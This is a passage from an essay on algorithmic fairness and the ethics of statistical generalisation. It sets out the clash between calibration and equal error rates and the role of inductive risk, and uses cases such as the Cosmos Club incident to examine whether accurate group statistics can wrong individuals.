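| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A (20%) as in group B (5%). If the program cut group A's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping its flags equally reliable, it would catch only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders. If it raised group B's rate to 20% while catching the same number of reoffenders, half of its flags in that group would be wrong.

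Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, here called x, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

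p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Because x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect predictor, which gives every reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0. Meeting the three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed criteria and argues that a plainly fair algorithm can violate all of them except calibration, even when base rates are equal. He disagrees with the many scholars who conclude that every algorithm must be unfair in some way. In a simplified version of his example, with invented numbers, each person carries a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%.

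| | Coins | Flips expected to land heads | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 10 with a 90% chance, 10 with a 10% chance | 10 of 20 | 10% |
| Room 2 | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance | 10 of 20 | 40% |

The program reports every coin's true chance, so it is calibrated and nobody could predict better. Its false-positive rate is four times as high in the second room only because the coins there are harder to predict. This does not seem to wrong the people in that room. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

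One reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that the other criteria are not necessary for every system but might be for some of the most widely used ones. The coin example also omits a common problem, because its program is given each coin's own chance, whereas a program for courts has to estimate a defendant's chance from what other people with similar records did. Unequal error rates can then be a sign that the records describe one group less accurately than another. Hedden allows for this, since he says only that unequal rates do not amount to unfairness, and they may still be evidence of it.

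The case for calibration has its own weakness. Its defenders often say that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a program gives all 400 people in a study a score of 50%, and these numbers turn out to reoffend:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
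| Black | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| White | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The score is calibrated for women, men, Black people and white people, but it is 20 points too low for Black women. Hu points out that critics can always find some group for which an imperfect predictor is miscalibrated, if necessary by grouping together the people it got wrong. Multicalibration extends calibration to more groups, but someone has to choose which ones.

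Other philosophers question whether fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration makes a process unfairly biased. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose replacing full calibration with a weaker condition that keeps some of its attractive properties and avoids the impossibility result because it is compatible with equal error rates.

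Hedden's argument is persuasive about predictions, his main subject, but he says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. A court that detains people based on a score is making decisions, and it may have good reason to care how many harmless people it detains from each group.

### How sure to be before acting

Anyone who acts on a probability must decide how high it has to be. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such cases inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgement should depend on how serious a mistake would be. In an example Johnson adapts from Rudner, engineers should demand more certainty about a buckle for a seat belt than about one for a trouser belt.

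A standard rule from decision theory makes the dependence exact. If C is the cost of acting when one shouldn't and M is the cost of failing to act when one should, acting has the lower expected cost whenever

probability > C/(C + M)

If leaving out a patient who needs extra care is nine times as bad as wasting a place on one who doesn't, the threshold for offering a place is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability that the patient needs it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A calibrated model supplies each patient's probability. Medical records can help show how much harm each mistake does, but someone still has to decide how the harm to a patient compares with the cost of a place.

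Johnson reads the dispute over COMPAS as one about inductive risk. Those who want to equalise false positives think that wrongly flagging Black defendants is harmful enough that courts should require more confidence before flagging them. The same mistake may also harm a Black defendant more, because the justice system already treats Black people worse. Supporters of the program also argue from risk, saying that judges would probably be more biased without it.

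The philosopher Richard Jeffrey is associated with the objection that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, describes a similar division of labour in its guide for practitioners, where the score belongs to the first of five steps and people carry out the rest. Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders answer that stating one's confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis.

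Johnson leaves that point unsettled, because most programs do more than report probabilities. They sort people into categories or make decisions automatically. A chatbot writing a story about a nurse also has to choose a pronoun, and can't give a probability instead. Even a program that only reports scores can influence the outcome. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, which fits the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that experts must consider how much weight people give to what they say.

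### Which measure counts as improvement

Studies of scale usually plot some measure of performance against parameters, data or compute, and the researchers choose the measure. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes the quality people want from the metric that stands in for it. For software that suggests the next words as someone types, the metric could be how many suggestions people accept, how many edits they make afterwards, or how long the writing takes. A larger model might get more suggestions accepted but cause more edits. Someone sending quick messages might call that an improvement, while a scientist writing a paper might not.

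Diaz and Madaio argue that this problem grows with the amount of data. A metric's value depends on whose data researchers use for testing, and larger datasets contain more communities, which can want incompatible things from a model. This makes a single metric more likely to misrepresent what some communities would call good performance. As evidence of incompatible values, Diaz and Madaio cite a study covering 233 countries and territories, in which people from different cultures disagreed about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. They also cite research showing that fairness in India involves caste and religion in ways that Western measures do not capture.

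The disagreements are real, but the claim that they grow with data is supported by reasoning, not by an experiment. As part of their evidence, Diaz and Madaio cite the finding that larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA, a trend that later models reversed, and the rise in "criminal" labels among CLIP models. Both examples show performance getting worse on a fixed measure, and neither shows that different communities wanted different measures.

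A larger dataset may also reveal disagreements among a model's users, and it can give researchers enough examples to report a separate result for each community. But a developer can't use those results alone to decide what to do when the best model for one community is not the best for another.

### Do values enter the inference itself?

The choices so far concern what a program is for and how people use or judge it. Johnson argues that values also enter when we draw conclusions from data. Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses, which philosophers call underdetermination. To choose among them, a scientist or a program needs assumptions that the evidence does not supply, such as a preference for simple explanations or for ones that agree with accepted theories. Defenders of value-free science say that these preferences are standards for finding the truth and have nothing to do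 with politics.

Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that no one can cleanly separate the two kinds of standard. If accepted theories have ignored women, preferring new theories that agree with the accepted ones helps keep women out of view, while preferring novel theories works against this. On this argument, a scientist needs social or political reasons to choose between the two preferences.

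Johnson also describes the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Some 20 years later, driving research found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to affect their driving. Johnson attributes this to researchers valuing simplicity and taking men's metabolism as the standard case. She argues that in a society that already treated men as the norm, preferring simplicity also meant adopting that social value.

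Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of these steps are too quick. He agrees that learning requires assumptions, and cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method works well in every possible situation. But an assumption can simply be a belief about the subject. His example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They designed its network on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. That assumption did not come from the training data, but it is still a belief about images that can be true or false.

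Sterkenburg also argues that general learning rules can be justified on grounds of accuracy. One common rule is to choose, from a fixed set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, the set of candidates is not too varied, and there are enough examples, the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best candidate. A critic can ask what ultimately justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, but Sterkenburg replies that if nothing can justify that expectation, moral and political values can't either.

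On this view, Ambien looks like a case of a false assumption. Social attitudes may explain why researchers made it, but evidence about how women's bodies process the drug showed it was wrong.

Sterkenburg still accepts Johnson's conclusion that value judgements enter machine learning in practice. The digit program's designers chose their measure of error partly because their training method could not minimise the number of mistakes directly. They also judged that digits from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, were representative enough. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in Johnson's sense, and he doubts that anyone can neatly separate the learning step from the decisions around it. He does not try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which he says people generally regard as the strongest.

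The dispute matters for the factual half of the claim under test because, if standards of accuracy were political, "larger models are more accurate" would be partly a political statement. Sterkenburg's account fits the evidence better. A developer's values may explain why a program predicts costs instead of illness, but they don't change whether its cost predictions are right.

### What more data can settle

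Starting assumptions usually matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose two analysts estimate what share of patients benefit from a treatment. One first guesses 80% and the other 20%, and each gives the guess as much weight as ten patients. After ten real patients, five of whom benefit, their estimates are 65% and 35%. After 1,000 patients, 500 of whom benefit, they are 50.3% and 49.7%. But they could still agree on the wrong answer if the patients they studied differ from the ones they want to treat.

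The conflict between calibration and equal error rates depends on what kind of data the developers add. A program that had no information about anyone and gave everybody the same score would have equal error rates. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training leads to calibration within groups in many settings, even when developers don't aim for it. They also prove that the closer a program comes to the best predictions its information allows, the more it violates other fairness criteria, including one related to equal error rates. Adding more records of the same kind can therefore make the conflict worse.

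More informative records about each person can narrow the gap in false-positive rates. If better information raised the PPV in the two invented groups from 80% to 95% and cut the FNR from 20% to 5%, the false-positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and 1.25%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to less than four, although a non-reoffender in group A would still be four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The gap disappears only when the program stops making mistakes. The choice of threshold also matters less as predictions approach certainty, because few people are left with probabilities between 10% and 50%.

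However much data a program is trained on, someone still has to choose its target and how to measure its errors. Suppose nine patients out of ten cost $1,000 a year and the tenth costs $91,000. A program that minimises the average squared error will predict $10,000, the mean, for a patient it knows nothing about. One that minimises the average absolute error will predict $1,000, the median. Adding a million patients in the same proportions would change neither prediction. The mean is useful to an insurer setting a budget, and the median to a patient who wants to know what a typical year costs.

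## Whether an accurate generalisation about a group can still be wrong

Choosing a target or a threshold is a decision about how to use a prediction. Philosophers also disagree about whether a true statistic about a group can be a bad reason to believe something about one of its members. Some think the belief can be faultless even when acting on it is wrong. Others think the belief itself is flawed, but disagree about why and whether more evidence would fix it.

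### The woman at the Cosmos Club

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the club, a white woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin suggested that she try one of the attendants, all of whom were in uniform. He had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black men.

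Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, asks what the woman's mistake was. A Black man in the lobby was very likely to work there, so she hadn't made the classic error of ignoring the base rate. Gendler illustrates that error with a pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time. He reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Of every 100 fighters he meets, he will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones, but he will also call 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones Cambodian. His report is therefore right in only 12 of 29 cases, or 41%, though most people put the figure well above 50%.

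Gendler adds that many of her readers will have guessed Franklin was Black before she told them, because she had mentioned his book *From Slavery to Freedom*. These readers relied on cultural associations much as the woman did.

In "On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias", Tamar Gendler concludes that people who live in a society structured by race, but reject its racial categories, must either avoid learning certain facts about racial groups or learn them and spend mental effort holding back the associations that come with them. In one set of experiments she cites, white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black person than after talking to a white person, and those with stronger negative associations did worst.

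Both of these problems affect how well people think, but Gendler also sees a moral conflict. Living in such a society, she writes, "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". She describes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, but most rejected the same reasoning once they learned that the risk correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler allows that there may be good moral reasons to spread insurance costs more evenly, but people who refuse even to consider the figures are ignoring relevant information.

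On her account, more evidence can't correct a true but objectionable regularity, because the regularity is not an error. Better statistics would make the dilemma sharper, and it would disappear only if the regularity did.

*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that people can avoid the costs Gendler describes, because they don't activate everything they have learned and can arrange their surroundings so that the unwanted associations seldom come to mind. This answers the worry about mental effort, but it doesn't settle whether the woman should have relied on the base rate when she saw Franklin. Trying to forget stereotypes isn't a good solution either because, as *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* points out, people who didn't know them couldn't recognise when someone else was using them to wrong a person.

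### Blaming the action

One way to resolve the conflict is to say that the woman reasoned well but behaved badly. Bolinger (2020), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, reads Frederick Schauer's and David Boonin's work on racial profiling as suggesting this view, but rejects it. If the woman had thought that Franklin was probably an attendant but checked for a uniform before speaking, she would have used the statistic without insulting anyone. On this view, moral considerations affect how she should act on a probability but not the probability itself.

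The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* also attributes the harm to conduct, using the example of a judge who mistakes a Black lawyer in a suit for a defendant. The harm comes from the accumulated insult of such presumptions, and it is the same whether the judge relied on a stereotype or on an accurate count of who comes to court. More evidence about defendants in general would therefore not excuse the judge.

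This explanation works less well when nobody acts on the belief. Gardiner (2018), in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, discusses such a case from the philosopher Rima Basu. Spencer, a waiter, reads that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. When Jamal, a Black diner, sits in another waiter's section, Spencer correctly predicts that he will tip less than average. Spencer never serves Jamal, so if he has wronged him, the wrong must lie in the belief itself. A defender of the conduct view could reply that Spencer hasn't wronged anyone yet, and that we are bothered by how he may treat the next Black customer he serves.

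### Requiring more evidence

Basu thinks that Spencer's belief wrongs Jamal and that his evidence was not good enough to justify it. This is a form of moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes can partly determine whether a belief is justified. It conflicts with evidentialism, which holds that justification depends only on the evidence. Mark Schroeder, who has written with Basu, gives a motive for moral encroachment in a passage Gardiner quotes: "I hold out hope that epistemic rationality does not require racism."

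Basu's version raises the amount of evidence a person needs. According to Gardiner, Basu points out that the statistic at the Cosmos Club was a product of racism. Race may have been the best single clue to who worked there, but someone who relies on a fact produced by injustice should look for further evidence before forming a belief.

Sarah Moss puts more weight on the possibility that a person is an exception. In a case Gardiner adapts from her, a consultant visits a firm where almost every woman employee is an administrative assistant. He sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is an assistant. On Moss's view, he has a moral duty to keep in mind that she may be an exception, and he has done nothing to rule that out. The duty applies even if he concludes only that she is *probably* an assistant.

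Bolinger is concerned with acceptance, which means treating a question as closed and no longer looking for evidence about it. One way to be justified in accepting something is to have evidence so good that certainty wouldn't change the best choice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the woman is 95% sure that Franklin is an attendant. Getting her coat sooner gains 1 point, a mistake loses 10, and waiting for someone in uniform scores 0. Handing him the ticket has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45. That is better than waiting, just as it would be if she were certain, so she can treat the matter as settled. If a mistake loses 30 points instead, the expected value falls to −0.55, so waiting is better and she can't treat the matter as settled.

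Bolinger argues that when many people make the same guess, Black Americans lose opportunities to be recognised as people of high status, which limits their chances of advancement. The woman therefore has a stronger moral reason to avoid adding to this pattern than to avoid an odd guess that nobody else makes. Her mistake may deserve the higher figure for this reason, even if it doesn't seem to when considered alone.

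So far this resembles the argument from inductive risk, with a threshold that rises with the seriousness of a mistake. But Bolinger thinks the kind of evidence matters as well as the probability. If one company owns 90% of the buses in a town, that alone doesn't entitle a court to hold it liable for an accident involving an unidentified bus. If two companies own equal numbers, testimony from a witness who is right 80% of the time when identifying the bus could be enough, even though the chance of a mistake is higher.

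A uniform can also justify accepting that its wearer is staff. Bolinger imagines Franklin going to a Halloween party dressed as a staff member. A woman who asks him for her coat is just as mistaken as the one at the Cosmos Club, but Franklin has little reason to complain because he chose the costume.

Bolinger also demands less than Basu and Moss. She thinks group statistics can sometimes justify high confidence, as long as the person remains open to further evidence. In another of her examples, someone at the club wants a drink and walks over to Franklin, knowing that staff wear nameplates and that a mistake will be obvious before either of them speaks. That person may assume he is an attendant, since being wrong would only mean a short walk for nothing.

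On all three accounts, evidence could correct the fault, but more data about the group is unlikely to be enough. If 5% of the Black men at the club are members, counting more of them would still leave a 95% chance that any one of them is staff. Looking at what Franklin is wearing would help much more.

### Gardiner's case for ordinary evidence

Gardiner agrees that the people in these examples may be at fault, but thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain why. Suppose 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one bird has died. We can conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Nothing moral is at stake in this case, but the same limit applies to the consultant, who goes too far if he concludes outright that the woman is an assistant.

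Most people in such situations also ignore evidence they already have. Franklin was 80, wasn't wearing a uniform and was entertaining friends. The consultant could notice more about the person in the corridor than that she is a woman. She may also be wearing a business suit, leaving a private office and older than the firm's assistants, and each of these facts changes the odds.

People also misjudge what they can infer about one person from a difference between groups. Gardiner points out that very few people of any race commit robbery. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 in one group and 2 in 1,000 in another, the second rate would be double the first, but 998 of every 1,000 people in the second group would still not be robbers. Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, uses a similar argument against the idea that crime statistics partly excuse people who mistakenly attack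 someone in self-defence. Most such statistics give no good reason to single out a particular group, and even with those that do, the probability that a given member is a threat remains negligible.

Gardiner's most basic objection to moral encroachment is that justification should depend only on things like evidence and truth, though she admits that her opponents deny this. She also objects that moral encroachment can justify beliefs that fit badly together. Most people in the world have brown eyes, and the share is higher among prisoners. Moral encroachment seems to imply that believing a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes is justified, but believing the same about a randomly chosen prisoner is not, because being in prison is morally significant, even though the second belief has better support. Bolinger can largely avoid this objection because she allows high confidence based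 on statistics, but the objection is harder for Moss to avoid because her requirement covers beliefs about what is probable.

In another of Gardiner's examples, a teacher believes that half the class will do better than average but suspends judgement about the other half, which may be kind but isn't rational. Refusing to apply statistics to individuals can also hide injustice. If Black people are more likely to go to prison, particular people face that higher risk, and Gardiner thinks we should acknowledge it.

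Some beliefs seem objectionable even when the evidence for them is excellent. Gardiner argues that this is because they belong to a bad understanding of the world. Spencer could attribute Black diners' lower tips to lower incomes and different customs, or take them as a sign that Black diners are stingy. On Basu's account, enough evidence about tipping should eventually remove the fault in his belief. Gardiner replies that if Spencer despises people who tip less, more evidence that they do so won't improve his attitude.

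She considers this contempt an epistemic error too, because it rests on a misunderstanding of what the difference means. She argues that no true fact "is genuinely racist", because everyone has equal moral worth whatever the averages are. This is the least convincing part of her argument. Spencer could know everything about incomes and customs and still look down on people who tip badly. Calling his contempt a misunderstanding makes it easier to maintain that every wrongful belief contains an epistemic fault, but statistics could no longer reveal that fault.

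### Mistaking where a statistic holds

*Inductive reasoning involving social kinds*, a work on race-based policies such as racial profiling and affirmative action, divides the usual argument for such policies into three steps: describing a statistical pattern, extending it to unobserved cases, and adding a view about what should be done. The second step can be mistaken even when the description is accurate.

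Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that people who believe an accurate statistic about a group are often wrong about where else it applies. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, often unstated, of when it would continue to hold. If that idea is wrong, the person will draw false conclusions from a true figure. Munton calls a statistic projectable to a new case when it is legitimate to extend it to that case.

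Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives an example in which almost all Dalmatians in Britain are infertile, mostly because their owners have had them spayed. A friend asks whether she should have her Dalmatian spayed, and you tell her not to bother because the dog is almost certainly infertile already. The statistic is accurate for Dalmatians in general, but it doesn't apply to one whose owner is still deciding whether to have it spayed.

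Surveying another 10,000 Dalmatians wouldn't correct this mistake, because the figure was already accurate. You need to know why the dogs are infertile. Then you can also tell which dogs the statistic describes.

In the interview, Munton gives the example of women in science and mathematics. Women make up about 20% of American students majoring in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and men score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of spatial ability. Both figures could be accurate without showing what would happen if nobody expected girls to be worse at mathematics. Someone who treats them as a measure of women's natural talent or interest is applying them to circumstances where they might not hold.

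The opposite mistake is to assume that social expectations explain every difference. Hear This Idea points out that old people would still run more slowly than young people even if society expected them to be just as fast. Finding the real explanation can be hard because researchers can test a teaching method in a randomised trial, but they can't rerun a whole society without its beliefs about gender.

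Munton argues that when a belief in a true statistic is objectionable, the fault can lie in its scope. Evidence about what causes the trait could correct this fault, but more evidence about how common the trait is could not. The same fault can affect beliefs about dogs or trees, so it doesn't depend on moral stakes, although the consequences are usually worse when the belief is about people.

Munton's explanation doesn't obviously cover the woman at the Cosmos Club. The woman applied a statistic about Black men at the club to a Black man at the club, and she may have had no opinion about Black men elsewhere. If she also thought Black men were naturally suited to being servants, Munton's account would identify an error, but she insulted Franklin whether or not she thought so.

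### Starting from a different guess

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, deny Gendler's dilemma. They argue that a rational person may be slow to follow the statistic, but they don't claim that following it is irrational. In their example, you read a reliable study of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start a job at your local university, and consider how likely she is to be a faculty member.

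The study's figures alone give 30%. On the Bayesian account of reasoning, the answer also depends on your starting guess, as it did for the two analysts estimating a treatment's benefit. You can represent that guess as a number of imaginary women you have already met. If you start with one faculty member and one assistant, adding the study's 150 faculty members and 350 assistants gives 151 faculty members out of 502 women, or about 30%.

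Babic and Johnson King think you may choose the starting point partly by considering which mistake would be worse. If underestimating Mary's chance of being a faculty member is worse, you might start with 300 imaginary faculty members and 100 imaginary assistants. After the study you have 450 of each, so you consider Mary equally likely to be either. You have still followed the rules of probability and taken the evidence into account.

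The table extends their example to larger studies that also find that 30% of women are faculty. The last column uses a starting point with the same average as theirs but gives it much less weight.

| Women in the study | Start with 1 faculty member, 1 assistant | Start with 300 and 100 | Start with 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 500 | 30.1% | 50% | 30.4% |
| 5,000 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
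| 50,000 | 30.0% | 30.4% | 30.0% |

The last column shows a weakness in the argument. A concern about underestimating Mary could justify starting at 75%, but it doesn't explain why that guess should count for as much as meeting 400 women. If it counts for only as much as meeting four, the study brings you almost to 30%. Babic and Johnson King say that many starting points are permissible but leave open where the limits are, so their answer to Gendler depends on whether a starting point weighted this heavily is permissible.

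They accept that enough evidence would lead anyone with a permissible starting point to think that Mary is more likely to be an assistant. They don't think this brings the dilemma back, because they doubt that morality requires unlimited reluctance. Refusing to believe that a woman is an assistant can suggest that the job is shameful. In their view, more data eventually brings everyone close to the true statistic, and the moral choice affects how quickly they get there.

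### Bias and the choice of norm

These disagreements make it hard to say whether the woman at the Cosmos Club was biased. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, much as Danks and London do. A habit of guessing from base rates might satisfy a norm of accurate prediction but violate a norm against presuming someone's status from their race. More evidence could show whether the habit departs from either norm, but not which norm should apply.

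*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* applies this problem to the example of a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because they face discrimination in schools, housing and work, and they really are less likely to repay. One person may call the algorithm unbiased because its predictions are accurate, while another may call it biased because it adds to an unjust inequality.

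The paper argues that calling an algorithm biased in public debate usually implies that someone ought to fix the algorithm, compensate people or stop using it. It also argues that when the speaker is trying to exercise power, for instance by writing regulations or leading a protest, such a demand is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. The paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care about acting morally.

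The paper compares two versions of a program that screens for eye disease. Without the program, trained staff detect 90% of serious cases. The first version detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Strict egalitarians would object to the new gap, but people who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone might not, since both groups do better than before. On the paper's account, a regulator shouldn't call this version biased. The second version detects only 89% of cases in that ethnic group. Doctors who used it for everyone would give the group worse care than it gets now, which would be unjust under every reasonable theory of justice.

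Contributing to an unjust situation is also not enough to make an algorithm morally wrong. The paper gives the example of Taylor Swift, who probably owes some of her success to advantages such as being white and conventionally attractive. Selling concert tickets makes her richer and may widen unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe that she does anything wrong by selling them.

The proposed test also requires an algorithm to be less accurate for some groups than for others. If the bank's predictions are equally accurate for both groups, campaigners demanding that the bank change its algorithm shouldn't call it biased, even if the predictions reflect an unjust inequality. The restriction doesn't apply to philosophical discussion, or to a company deciding whether its own algorithm is good enough to use.

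This approach favours the least demanding of the reasonable theories of justice, which usually means leaving the algorithm alone. The rule may also fail its own test, because telling campaigners not to call the bank's algorithm biased is itself a moral demand. Someone who thinks banks should help to reduce inequality could reasonably disagree with it.
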